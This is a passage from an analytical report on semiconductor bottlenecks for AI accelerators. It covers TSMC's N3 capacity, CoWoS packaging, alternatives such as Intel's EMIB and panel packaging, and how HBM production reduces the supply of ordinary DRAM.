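Chiam and colleagues' figure of more than 100 per cent is a forecast for N3 alone in the second half of 2026. TSMC gives only the direction of its overall utilisation, which rose in both the first and second quarters, and that average includes older processes. Wei told analysts in July that demand for older nodes was "not that strong" outside a few areas such as power-management chips and image sensors. Overall utilisation can therefore be below 100 per cent even when leading-edge capacity is full. If half of a company's capacity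 ran at 102 per cent and the other half at 88, the average would be 95 per cent.

Production lines also slow down as they fill. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a wafer's total time at a machine, including waiting, is five times its processing time if the machine is busy 80 per cent of the time, and twenty times if it is busy 95 per cent of the time. Fabs schedule their work much better than this model assumes, but waiting times still climb steeply near full capacity. Pushing more wafers into a full line can therefore lengthen the roughly 16 weeks between logic fabrication and a finished accelerator without adding much to monthly output.

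### Getting more N3 wafers without a new fab

According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC can't start more N3 wafers because it lacks the cleanroom space for more machines. Wei said in January that a new fab takes two to three years to build and that TSMC would concentrate on productivity in 2026 and 2027. In practice this means reusing its existing machines and floor space.

TSMC's most direct way to add N3 capacity is to convert N5 tools, which it is doing in Tainan. The tools already have cleanroom space, and much of the equipment suits both processes. But each converted tool reduces capacity for N5, which still produces Blackwell. The net gain in accelerators is smaller than the gain in N3 wafers, and it depends on how much of the lost N5 capacity would have gone to phones, PCs or older network chips. N5 revenue was still slightly higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, so the conversions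 have not yet visibly reduced it.

TSMC can also move individual process steps to another fab. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and the most heavily used group of machines limits the line's output. If this group can do 200,000 operations a month and each wafer needs 20, the line can finish 10,000 wafers a month. If another fab takes over two of the 20, the same machines can handle about 11,100 wafers, or 111 per cent of the line's original rating. This works only if the busiest machines were doing the steps that move and the other fab has suitable machines free. TSMC is moving some N3 layers in this way, according to Chiam and colleagues, and the sharing of capacity among nodes that Wei mentions is probably the same practice.

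Higher throughput comes from many small changes, such as less idle time between batches or quicker repairs. Wei said that using AI in TSMC's own fabs had improved productivity by 1 or 2 per cent, a gain he described as free. At a million N3 wafers a year, 2 per cent would be 20,000 extra wafers. That would help a company short of dies, but it is far smaller than a gap of 30 to 50 per cent.

As a fourth measure, TSMC plans to wind down two old fabs, which process 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, and use the space to support leading-edge products. It hasn't said whether it will use the space for wafer production, packaging or something else.

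TSMC publishes no wafer count for any of these measures, so the best evidence of their combined effect is indirect. In January the company expected its 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30 per cent. By October it expected about 44 per cent, a difference of about $17 billion. Wei had said in January that the year's capital spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026, so the increase can't have come from newly started fabs. Existing lines must have produced some of it, but the N2 ramp-up, higher prices and packaging could also have contributed, and the public figures don't separate them.

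### CPUs for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running code, searching files and operating other programs. Accelerators run the model, while CPUs run most of the other software. Chiam and colleagues attribute the rising demand for CPUs to preparing data, coordinating work and reinforcement learning, in which a model trains by practising tasks. They expect the number of CPUs per GPU to rise gradually.

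Many of these CPUs, such as Nvidia's Vera and AMD's Venice, use the same nodes as accelerators. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance wafer allocation between CPUs and accelerators. A GPU is of little use in a server without a host CPU, so TSMC can't solve the shortage by favouring GPUs.

As a rough example, if a GPU uses 1,600 mm² of N3 silicon and a CPU uses 800 mm², two GPUs sharing one CPU take 4,000 mm². If agents require one CPU per GPU instead, the same two GPUs and their CPUs take 4,800 mm². A fixed supply of wafers would then support about 17 per cent fewer GPUs, even with no change to the GPU's design. Losses at the wafer's edge and from defects would alter the result a little.

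The real effect is harder to measure. Wei said in April that TSMC could not tell CPUs for AI servers from those for conventional servers, so it excludes both from its AI revenue. But 东方财富网's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (2026) summarises TSMC as saying on its October call that CPU demand from agents was growing and still far exceeded current supply.

### Why TSMC didn't build more N3 earlier

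The AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, as Chiam and colleagues point out. They say the company was caught flat-footed. TSMC spent about $66 billion in 2021 and 2022 together, about $30 billion in 2023, $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. (The company gave only the last two as annual figures in January. The others follow from its three-year total of $101 billion and its five-year total of $167 billion.)

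A new fab produces its first output two to three years after the decision to build it, so N3 capacity in 2026 depends heavily on what TSMC decided in 2023 and 2024. TSMC spent about $30 billion a year in that period, which had to cover preparations for N2, fabs abroad, older processes and packaging as well as N3.

In 2021 TSMC announced that it would spend about $100 billion over three years, and it spent roughly $96 billion. It was cautious in that it did not raise spending in 2023 or 2024, while orders for accelerators were rising rapidly.

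Asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei replied, "I'm also very nervous about it", and said that investing carelessly would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. Overbuilding is risky because a fab's fixed costs remain even when it is partly empty. In the example above, a fab that was 70 per cent full kept only a fifth of its profit, and at about 60 per cent it would lose money. Mistakes are also becoming more expensive, because each unit of N2 capacity needs substantially more investment than the same amount of N3.

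TSMC doesn't take customers' forecasts at face value either. Wei said in July that every customer tells the truth about its expected demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth". If four designers each plan to win half of a market, their forecasts add up to twice its size. A foundry that built enough capacity for all four would leave half of it idle. To check the forecasts, Wei spent three or four months before the January call talking to the cloud companies that buy the finished chips, and looked into their finances. TSMC also inspects the progress of data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

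TSMC's planning practices made the shortage worse. Historically, it stopped adding capacity to a node once it had reached its target. This worked when, as Sunny Lin of UBS noted in January, a node's revenue peaked in its second or third year. Phone makers then moved to the next process, so extra capacity on the old one would have arrived too late. Nodes now keep growing into their fourth or fifth year because, according to Wei, second and third waves of customers follow the first. On N3, accelerators are a later wave, and a much bigger one than TSMC had prepared for.

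Wei gave these explanations in 2026, and they describe how TSMC plans in general, not what it expected in 2023. TSMC must have known by then, or soon after, that large N3 accelerators were coming, since it works with customers at least two to three years ahead. It more likely misjudged how many accelerators those customers would want. Caution was easier to defend at the time, when phones and PCs were still the main users of N3 and demand outside AI was weak. Even in 2025, accelerators brought in less than a fifth of TSMC's revenue.

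In April 2026 TSMC made an exception to its old practice and announced new N3 fabs. The first should start volume production in 2027.

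## Why is CoWoS packaging scarce?

Nvidia and Google can't use a working N3 die until it is joined to its memory. TSMC's CoWoS lines do most of this joining, and they are also short of capacity. In July 2026 C.C. Wei of TSMC told analysts that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that CoWoS was still in short supply in September, although analysts disagree about whether it was still the input that limited accelerator output.

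TSMC has roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity every year since 2023. Demand has still exceeded supply because customers want more accelerators and each new accelerator needs more of a CoWoS wafer and more machine time.

### How TSMC builds a package

In the oldest version of the process, TSMC starts with a blank silicon wafer and etches narrow holes about a tenth of a millimetre deep. It lines the holes with an insulator, fills them with copper and prints several layers of fine wiring on top. This produces a wafer full of interposers, which contain no transistors, so a fab can make them on old equipment. But an interposer is bigger than the reticle limit, so the lithography machine has to print it in sections and line up the wires where the sections meet.

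Next, a machine places tested logic dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposers. Each chip has thousands of solder bumps, about 40 micrometres apart, and TSMC heats the wafer to melt them into joints. Liquid resin then seeps into the gap under the chips and hardens. Without the resin, the joints could crack as the silicon and the other materials expand by different amounts in use. TSMC also fills the spaces between the chips with a moulding compound and grinds the top flat, so that a cooler can draw heat straight from the silicon.

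TSMC then turns the wafer over, supports it on a carrier and thins the back until the copper in the holes is exposed. The copper now runs through the interposer and can carry power and signals from below. TSMC adds larger solder bumps to the back, saws the wafer into separate modules and solders each one to its substrate. More resin, a stiffening frame or lid, and final tests complete the accelerator.

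The chip-on-wafer half of the process runs up to the sawing step, and the on-substrate half covers the rest. The first half is much harder because the joints are smaller and a mistake can ruin several expensive chips at once, so outside companies took on the second half well before they could offer the first.

### Silicon, polymer and bridges

TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS, which differ in what carries the wiring between the chips.

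| Version | What carries the wiring | Main drawback | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One piece of silicon under all the chips | TSMC offers it only up to about 3.3 times the reticle limit | Nvidia Hopper, AMD MI300 and MI350, most Google TPUs |
| CoWoS-R | Copper wires in layers of polymer | The wires can't be as fine or as close together | Amazon Trainium3 and some Trainium2 |
| CoWoS-L | Small silicon bridges where chips meet, polymer layers elsewhere | More parts to place, and more bending as the package heats | Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin |

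A large, thin sheet of silicon is fragile, and each extra seam in its wiring is another place where a defect can occur. CoWoS-L avoids this by using silicon bridges only where the wiring has to be densest. But TSMC has to make and test the bridges, set them in moulding compound and build the polymer wiring around them before it can place any logic dies.

Capacity for one version of CoWoS can't automatically be used for another. When Nvidia moved from Hopper to Blackwell, investors interpreted a drop in its CoWoS-S orders as a drop in demand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied in January 2025 that the company was converting CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L and that its total CoWoS capacity was increasing. Estimates of CoWoS capacity usually combine all the versions, so they can hide a shortage of one of them.

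### Bigger packages on a round wafer

In 2020 TSMC and Broadcom announced a record interposer, twice the reticle limit. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the limit.

Larger interposers increase demand for CoWoS wafers because fewer fit on each wafer. If the interposers are square and touch each other, and TSMC leaves the outer 3 mm of the wafer unused, a straight grid holds 29 interposers of twice the limit. Each is 41.4 mm on a side, and they sit in rows of one, five, five, seven, five, five and one. At five times the limit, only twelve fit, as calculated earlier.

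A company that sells a million of the small packages needs about 34,500 CoWoS wafers. If it switches to the large ones and sells 20 per cent more packages, it needs 100,000 wafers, almost three times as many. Each large package gives the customer much more computing power, but the growth in wafer demand means that a packaging line can double its capacity and still be full.

Real interposers are often not square, and sawing them apart requires some space between them, so actual counts differ a little. HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) reports that TSMC is developing packages of nine and fourteen times the reticle limit. The same grid shows how poorly these packages would fit on a wafer. The last column gives the count for a square panel with the same unused border and an illustrative side length of 300 mm.

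| Interposer size | Side | Number per wafer | Share of wafer used | Number per panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × reticle limit | 41.4 mm | 29 | 70% | 49 |
| 5 × | 65.5 mm | 12 | 73% | 16 |
| 9 × | 87.9 mm | 5 | 55% | 9 |
| 14 × | 109.6 mm | 2 | 34% | 4 |

So far, the number of wafers TSMC needs to make a given number of packages has grown roughly in proportion to package area. Beyond five times the reticle limit, it grows faster than the area because more of each wafer is left unused at the edge. Going from five to fourteen times the limit multiplies the area by 2.8 and the number of wafers by six.

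Large packages also take longer to make and test. According to HardverFokusz.hu, bigger chips and more HBM reduce the hourly output of packaging equipment, and testing times have risen. If a tester needs 30 minutes per package, it can test 48 a day. If the next product needs 45 minutes, it can test 32, and the factory needs 50% more testers to maintain its output. Wei said in July that testers were in short supply and that some customers' products needed more of them. Estimates of capacity in wafers per month don't account for these testing limits.

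许 reports in *报道：台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压* that demand for advanced packaging has also spread from GPUs to server CPUs and custom AI chips. Chen's sources say Apple and Nvidia dominate TSMC's leading-edge and packaging resources. Apple's phone processors mostly use a different packaging process, so this doesn't mean Apple is taking a large share of CoWoS.

### How much capacity is there?

The monthly figures below are estimates by analysts and reporters, many of whom rely on the same equipment suppliers for information. TSMC does not publish these figures, and in October 2025 its management declined to quantify its CoWoS plan for 2026, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*.

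| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month at TSMC (estimated) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 200,000 or more |
| 2028 (forecast) | 260,000 |

The figures for the early years come partly from a TrendForce estimate published by the hardware site TechPowerUp in 2024. It put capacity at nearly 40,000 by the end of that year, up 150 per cent, which implies about 16,000 a year earlier. TweakTown's *TSMC to raise 3nm manufacturing costs by 5%* gave a lower figure for 2024, with capacity rising from 17,000 to 33,000 in the third quarter.

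TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites a range of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month for TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026. Equipment makers quoted in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) said that TSMC had originally planned 110,000 for that date but would exceed 130,000. They regarded the 2027 target of about 200,000 as a minimum, and optimists in the market expected 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, gives a 2028 target of 260,000, which the optimists think TSMC could reach about a year earlier.

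At its technology symposium in May 2026, TSMC forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 per cent a year on average from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce. Five years of growth at 80 per cent multiplies capacity by about 19, so if capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, it was at most about 10,600 in 2022. This fits the estimates for 2023, so the series is at least consistent with the growth rate, which is the only information TSMC has disclosed about CoWoS capacity.

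It also roughly agrees with Epoch AI's figure of 600,000 CoWoS wafers for 2025. If capacity rose steadily from 37,500 to 70,000 wafers a month during the year, lines running at full capacity would have processed about 645,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who models CoWoS output has to start from similar supply-chain estimates.

The year-end figures overstate production during the year because most of the new lines came too late to contribute a full year. Multiplying 130,000 by twelve gives 1.56 million wafers for 2026, but steady growth from 70,000 to 130,000 would give only 1.2 million.

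TrendForce's report also cites institutional investors' estimate that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand was about 20 per cent in June and would shrink to about 10 per cent by the end of 2026. At 130,000 wafers a month, a 10 per cent gap would be 13,000 or 14,000 wafers a month, about as much as TSMC's entire capacity at the end of 2023. Wei was more pessimistic a month later and did not say when the shortage would end.

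### Why TSMC can't simply add more lines

TSMC can gain little more output from better CoWoS yields. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* that they were above 98 per cent in May, so even perfect packaging would add only about 2 per cent to output. Yields could be below the average on the largest packages, which have more joints to get right, but for the process as a whole, more output has to come from more equipment.

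Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reported lead times of at least seven to nine months for that equipment in July, when TSMC had still not decided how to divide its orders among suppliers. A machine ordered that month would ship between February and April 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would then have to install and test it. HardverFokusz.hu gives lead times of six to eight months, but says that a new plant needs three years to reach full output. According to 东方财富网, construction crews at nearly all of TSMC's new plants were working in shifts around the clock.

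TSMC seems to have the money to expand packaging. It planned to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on expansion in 2026, with 10 to 20 per cent, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, going to packaging, testing, mask making and a few other things. Wei would not break the amount down further, because TSMC moves money to whichever tools are the bottleneck at the time.

Interposers are another possible bottleneck. TSMC makes its own but has started to look for outside supply. In October GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, agreed to make silicon interposers for TSMC in a five-year deal worth $2 billion, according to Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026). 钛媒体's *格芯与台积电达成20亿美元协议，将在美国生产先进封装硅中介层* says GlobalFoundries will be the first company to supply them from the United States. Production in New York will start to ramp up only in the first half of 2028, so the deal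 won't ease the current shortage. The Taiwanese foundry UMC already makes interposers in Singapore. According to TrendForce, it had capacity for about 3,000 (presumably wafers a month) earlier in the boom and wanted to double it. That capacity is tiny compared with what TSMC needs now.

#### The reported price rise

At the end of October several outlets reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* notes that the company had not confirmed this. 许 puts the increase at 10 to 20 per cent, and the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that outside packaging companies were preparing increases of the same size. Both took the story from Taiwan's *Commercial Times*. TrendForce's *CoWoS Booming, TSMC Price Hikes Reportedly Imminent* (2024) relayed an earlier report from the same newspaper of a planned 10 to 20 per cent rise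 for 2025.

A price rise is consistent with a shortage but doesn't prove that the shortage is getting worse, since TSMC's costs are rising too. It is also unlikely to reduce demand much from companies that are short of accelerators. If packaging accounts for $1,000 of the cost of an accelerator that sells for $30,000, a 20 per cent increase adds $200, less than 1 per cent of the selling price. The outside companies can reportedly raise prices too, which suggests that they don't have much idle capacity either.

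### Sending the work to other packaging companies

TSMC's customers can already have OSATs, mainly ASE/SPIL and Amkor, do some of the work. An OSAT can mount TSMC's finished modules on substrates, or do the whole job, starting with placing dies on an interposer wafer.

Only the second arrangement adds CoWoS wafers. An OSAT that only mounts modules frees some floor space and equipment at the end of TSMC's line, but if TSMC's chip-on-wafer machines are full, TSMC can't make more modules for it to mount. The figures in TrendForce's June report seem to refer to the full process. They show OSATs adding 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If both TSMC and the OSATs reach the top of their ranges, the industry's total would be close to 200,000, with the OSATs accounting for about 30 per cent. That would be a big change from 2024, when TrendForce described the expansion plans of TSMC's rivals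 as conservative.

OSATs are most experienced with CoWoS-S-type packages. In 2024, according to the estimate reported by TechPowerUp, Amkor and Intel were concentrating on this type and on Nvidia's H-series GPUs. Amkor's later work on the H200 for China is consistent with this. Nvidia most needs larger, bridge-based packages, which Blackwell and Rubin require. The capacity that is easiest to find outside TSMC is therefore better suited to custom chips with smaller packages.

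Before moving a product to an OSAT, a customer has to qualify the new line for it. The OSAT builds trial packages and checks how flat they stay when heated, how well the joints hold and how many packages work. It then heats and cools samples hundreds of times, exposes them to humidity and runs some of them hot for long periods. One standard test lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If the samples fail, the engineers change a material or a temperature setting and start again. These trials use up working logic dies and HBM. The companies also have to agree on who pays when a finished package fails, since the logic, the memory and the assembly now come from three different firms.

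Even so, outsourcing is the only alternative that already adds large volumes. Wang (2026) found that TSMC's OSAT partners were still expanding in July (*TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and AsiaAI.FYI lists Amkor and UMC among the companies gaining overflow orders.

### Intel's EMIB

Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) uses small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. Intel sets these bridges into the substrate, underneath the places where two chips meet. Other connections go straight down into the substrate. CoWoS-L also uses bridges, but TSMC builds them into a separate layer that it then has to mount on a substrate.

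Small bridges waste less of a round wafer than large interposers do. If each bridge has an area of 30 mm², about 2,200 fit on a wafer, enough for 110 packages with 20 bridges each. The same wafer could hold only five complete interposers, each eight times the reticle limit.

That is about the size Intel planned for 2026. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS* describes plans for packages of 120 by 120 mm with up to twelve HBM stacks and more than twenty bridges. It gives their size as roughly eight reticles, but a 120 mm square covers nearly seventeen, so the figure must refer to the chips rather than the whole substrate. By 2028 Intel wants packages of 120 by 180 mm, with more than 24 HBM stacks and at least 38 bridges.

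EMIB is also difficult to manufacture. The substrate has to hold the bridges in exactly the right position, even though it is mostly resin and copper and expands more than silicon when heated. Larger substrates also bend more. Each die needs fine bumps over the bridges and coarser ones elsewhere, and all of them have to make contact at once. A faulty bridge or a bad layer of wiring spoils the whole substrate, so EMIB moves part of the risk from the interposer maker to the substrate maker.

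A customer can't simply send dies designed for CoWoS to Intel, because the bumps have to match Intel's bridges and power has to reach the chips by a different route. The designer normally has to change the layout and then go through the same kind of reliability tests as with an OSAT. EMIB-T, a newer version, makes this easier because vertical connections through the bridges carry power straight up to the chips, much as a silicon interposer does. This is especially useful for HBM4, which has twice as many data connections as HBM3E.

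Intel has used EMIB in its own server processors for years. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Intel is offering EMIB-T for the custom AI chips of Google and Amazon, its existing outside users. Nvidia and AMD still depend on CoWoS for their main accelerators. Intel's dates show how large a package it expects to be able to build by then, not how many it will make. Public estimates of its output are far less detailed than those for CoWoS.

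Wei's reaction to a competing technology is some of the better evidence that the shortage is real. Asked in July about competition from EMIB-T, Wei welcomed it and hoped it would succeed, because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, so it can afford to lose some packaging work. But Wei would have less reason to welcome a competitor if TSMC's own packaging lines were short of orders.

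### Square panels

TSMC's answer to the round-wafer problem is CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate), which replaces the wafer with a square or rectangular panel, as Chen (2026) describes in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*. In the table above, a 300 mm square panel has only 27 per cent more area than a wafer, but it holds 80 per cent more packages that are nine times the reticle limit and twice as many that are fourteen times the limit.

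Much of the existing equipment is unsuitable for square panels. For example, factories coat wafers with liquid films by spinning them, but spinning a square panel leaves an uneven layer in the corners. A panel is also harder to keep flat than a silicon wafer, and its fine wiring has to line up from one side to the other. TSMC therefore has to qualify new machines and materials before any customer can test a product.

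According to TrendForce, TSMC set up a development line at its subsidiary VisEra in 2025 and expected to finish qualifying materials and equipment as early as June 2026. Pilot production is due in mid-2027. Wei said in July that a new packaging line would need about another year to mature, which fits the mid-2027 date if Wei meant this line. Nvidia will probably be the first customer, for its Feynman generation, and TrendForce expects full production in 2028 or 2029 in Chiayi, Taiwan, and in Arizona. The largest accelerators of 2027 will therefore still be made on round wafers or with Intel's bridges.

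## Why does making more HBM leave less ordinary memory?

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM from DRAM wafers that could have produced about three times as much ordinary memory, so making more HBM leaves fewer wafers for ordinary memory. TSMC, by contrast, can add CoWoS lines without taking anything from phone makers, who hardly use them.

Total memory output can grow even as memory makers shift wafers to HBM. In its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron forecast that the industry would ship about 20 per cent more bits of DRAM in 2026, because newer processes fit more bits on each wafer. But wafers used for HBM are not available for ordinary memory, so buyers can face a shortage of it even when total output grows.

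### Building a stack

A memory maker makes DRAM for HBM in much the same way as ordinary DRAM, but it also runs thousands of copper connections through each die. It forms these connections with the same etching, filling and grinding that TSMC uses for silicon interposers. The finished dies are a few hundredths of a millimetre thick.

The DRAM dies in an HBM stack have to be this thin because the stack should be no taller than the processor beside it, so that one flat cooler can touch both. An HBM4 stack can be about 0.775 mm tall, the thickness of a single ordinary wafer. That leaves about 0.06 mm for each layer and its joint in a stack with twelve DRAM layers and a base die, or about 0.045 mm with sixteen DRAM layers, which the HBM4 standard also allows. Thinner dies bend and crack more easily, and heat from the bottom of a sixteen-layer stack has more layers to cross.

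The companies join the layers in different ways. SK hynix stacks the dies, melts all the solder joints at once and then fills the gaps with liquid moulding compound. Samsung and Micron have relied on an adhesive film between the dies, and press each layer into place under heat.

Small losses multiply in stacking, as they do in packaging. If each bond in a twelve-layer stack succeeds 99 per cent of the time, all twelve succeed about 89 per cent of the time (0.99¹²).

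| Success rate per bond | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

If each layer is bonded successfully 99 per cent of the time, a factory has to build 113 twelve-layer stacks to get 100 good ones. That takes about 1,354 DRAM dies instead of 1,200, and most of the dies it throws away were fine before bonding. Spare connections let manufacturers repair some faulty stacks, which reduces the waste. The eight-layer stacks that Nvidia is considering for Rubin Ultra would also waste fewer dies.

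Dies also fail before stacking. Early in 2026, only about 60 per cent of Samsung's HBM4 dies worked, so an 89 per cent stacking yield would have left it with 53 sellable dies out of every 100. SK hynix said in October that its HBM4 yield had beaten its plan and it had raised its target, according to 권 and 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*, which gives no percentage.

### Three wafers for one

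The industry uses the term "trade ratio" for the number of bits of ordinary memory that a maker gives up to produce one bit of HBM. In December 2025 Micron put the ratio at 3 to 1 against DDR5, the standard memory in new PCs and servers, and said it rises with each generation of HBM. By June 2026 a Micron executive was saying "more than three", according to S&P Global (2026). Chiam and colleagues expect a ratio of nearly four for HBM4 and a higher one for HBM4E.

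Micron doesn't break its ratio down by cause, but an example with invented, plausible numbers shows how it can reach three. Suppose an ordinary DRAM die holds 3 GB in 60 mm², and 90 per cent of the dies work. An HBM die with the same capacity also needs circuits that read many parts of the memory at once, copper connections, and clear space around those connections. These additions double the die's area to 120 mm². A smaller share of the HBM dies work, because they are larger and have more manufacturing steps that can go wrong, and some of the working dies are lost during stacking.

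| Change, added to the ones above it | Usable GB per wafer | Trade ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM, 60 mm² per die | 2,950 | 1.0 |
| More circuits for speed, 95 mm² | 1,820 | 1.6 |
| Vertical connections, 120 mm² | 1,430 | 2.1 |
| Die yield falls from 90% to 70% | 1,110 | 2.7 |
| 89% of twelve-layer stacks work | 980 | 3.0 |

In this example, die size accounts for most of the ratio. Better yields could bring it down to about two, but no further unless the designers also shrink the die.

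If a company moves 10,000 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, it gives up 29.5 million GB of ordinary memory and gets 9.8 million GB of HBM. That is about 273,000 stacks, enough for 34,000 Rubin GPUs with eight stacks each.

Those GPUs also need ordinary memory. Two Rubin GPUs share one Vera CPU, so 34,000 GPUs need 17,000 CPUs. At the full 1,536 GB per CPU, they take about 26 million GB of low-power DRAM, nearly as much as the 10,000 wafers would have yielded if the company had kept using them for ordinary DRAM. If low-power DRAM needs as much wafer area per gigabyte as other ordinary DRAM, Nvidia's decision to halve the memory beside each CPU saves about 4,400 wafers for every 10,000 that go into the GPUs' HBM.

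HBM4 worsens the trade-off between HBM and ordinary memory, partly because of its extra data connections and partly because of Nvidia's speed requirements. If one working stack in five is too slow for Nvidia and no other customer buys it, the ratio in the example rises from 3.0 to 3.75. Nvidia later cut Rubin's bandwidth, which should have reversed some of that increase.

Samsung said on its October earnings call that the next generations of HBM, HBM4E and HBM5, have larger dies and more metal wiring steps, both of which limit supply (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*). The extra wiring steps don't use more wafer area, but they do take more machine time per wafer. A fab whose wiring tools are already full will therefore finish fewer wafers a month, and a comparison of bits per wafer leaves out that loss.

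#### HBM's share of all DRAM wafers

Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25 per cent fall in shipments of consumer devices would free memory equal to about 7 per cent of 2026 DRAM demand, or nearly 80 per cent of HBM demand. HBM must therefore make up about 9 per cent of DRAM bits. It would use about 22 per cent of DRAM wafers at a trade ratio of three, and about 28 per cent at a ratio of four.

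Makers can't replace phone memory with HBM bit for bit. If HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit, the wafers behind that 80 per cent would meet only about 27 per cent of the year's HBM demand.

### The base die

The base die at the bottom of each stack passes data between the DRAM layers and the processor. Through HBM3E, SK hynix made this die on its own production lines. For HBM4, SK hynix uses one of TSMC's advanced logic processes, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*. Logic processes make faster circuits that use less power, which helps when the die has to handle twice as many connections.

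Micron designs and makes its HBM4 base dies in-house, so it doesn't have to compete for a foundry's wafers. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on its own foundry's 4-nanometre process, and said in October that their yield was the highest the foundry had ever achieved so early in production. But Samsung has to share the foundry's lines with outside customers, and it expects demand for its processes at 8 nanometres and below to push utilisation above 100 per cent.

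If a base die is also 120 mm² and 90 per cent of base dies work, the 10,000 DRAM wafers in the example need about 650 logic wafers for their base dies. The compute dies for the same 34,000 GPUs need about 1,780 wafers, using the earlier figures of 64 dies per wafer and a 60 per cent usable yield. If all the base dies were made on N3, Rubin's demand for N3 wafers would rise by more than a third.

Only some HBM base dies use N3, the most crowded node. C.C. Wei has said that base dies use it, but TSMC has also developed HBM4 base dies on N5 and on a 12-nanometre-class process, which current accelerators don't need for their compute dies. More may move to N3, since customers want to add their own functions to the base die in later versions of HBM.

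Son In-jun, an analyst at the Korean brokerage Eugene Investment & Securities, expects HBM5 base dies to need 2-nanometre-class or finer processes. According to 권, Son also thinks SK hynix will use Intel as well as TSMC for these dies, but SK hynix says it has not decided anything.

### How the three suppliers compare

SK hynix led HBM for years, but Samsung has caught up quickly with HBM4. 권 reports that Samsung's HBM4 revenue more than tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026 and reached 60 per cent of its HBM sales. SK hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in volume and revenue only in the fourth quarter.

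| | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Forecast share of HBM shipments, 2026 | 47% | 32% | 20% |
| Forecast share of HBM shipments, 2027 | 39% | 40% | 21% |
| HBM4 base die | TSMC | Own foundry, 4 nm | In-house |
| Announced HBM4 speed per pin | 11.7 Gbps | 11.7 Gbps, up to 13 | Over 11 Gbps |
| HBM4E | Delivered samples in Q2 2026 | Production from first half of 2027 | Production ramp in 2027 |

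The shipment forecasts are from Counterpoint Research, as cited by Eugene. The one-point difference for 2027 is far too small to predict which company will lead. Samsung's rising output is a firmer reason for optimism about the company, and Son thinks Samsung could lead in both volume and revenue that year.

It is less clear whether Samsung had already taken the lead in the third quarter, as Bernstein estimated. 반 (2026), in *삼성도 HBM 1년치 완판… 고성능 메모리 ‘초격차’ 달린다*, still ranked it second at the end of October. Samsung's own account fits that ranking a little better. The company said it had reached its goal of matching its HBM share to its share of the whole DRAM market, about 38 per cent. That would leave SK hynix with about 44 per cent if Micron kept its 18 per cent. Bernstein's revenue figures would instead give Samsung about 44 per cent. Samsung could have beaten its goal by that much, but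 it was not reported as saying so.

#### Qualification and speed

Before buying a supplier's stacks in volume, a customer has to qualify them by testing whether they run reliably at the required speed beside its own processor. Nvidia doesn't publish the results, so shipments are the best available evidence that a supplier has passed. Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin in March 2026. By June, its HBM4 output was growing about twice as fast as its twelve-layer HBM3E output had at the same stage, according to S&P Global.

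Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that Micron was lagging behind its two rivals in HBM4. That doesn't quite fit with the speeds above 11 Gbps that Micron had advertised three months earlier. The two accounts can both be true if Micron could make stacks that fast but not enough of them, or if its first shipments ran more slowly.

Samsung has promoted speed most aggressively. 快科技's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026) reports that Samsung's HBM4 runs stably at 11.7 Gbps and can reach 13 Gbps. Nvidia has had less reason to pay extra for Samsung's fastest parts since it lowered Rubin's requirement to about 9.4 Gbps, but customers with more demanding designs may still want them.

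### When ordinary memory became the better business

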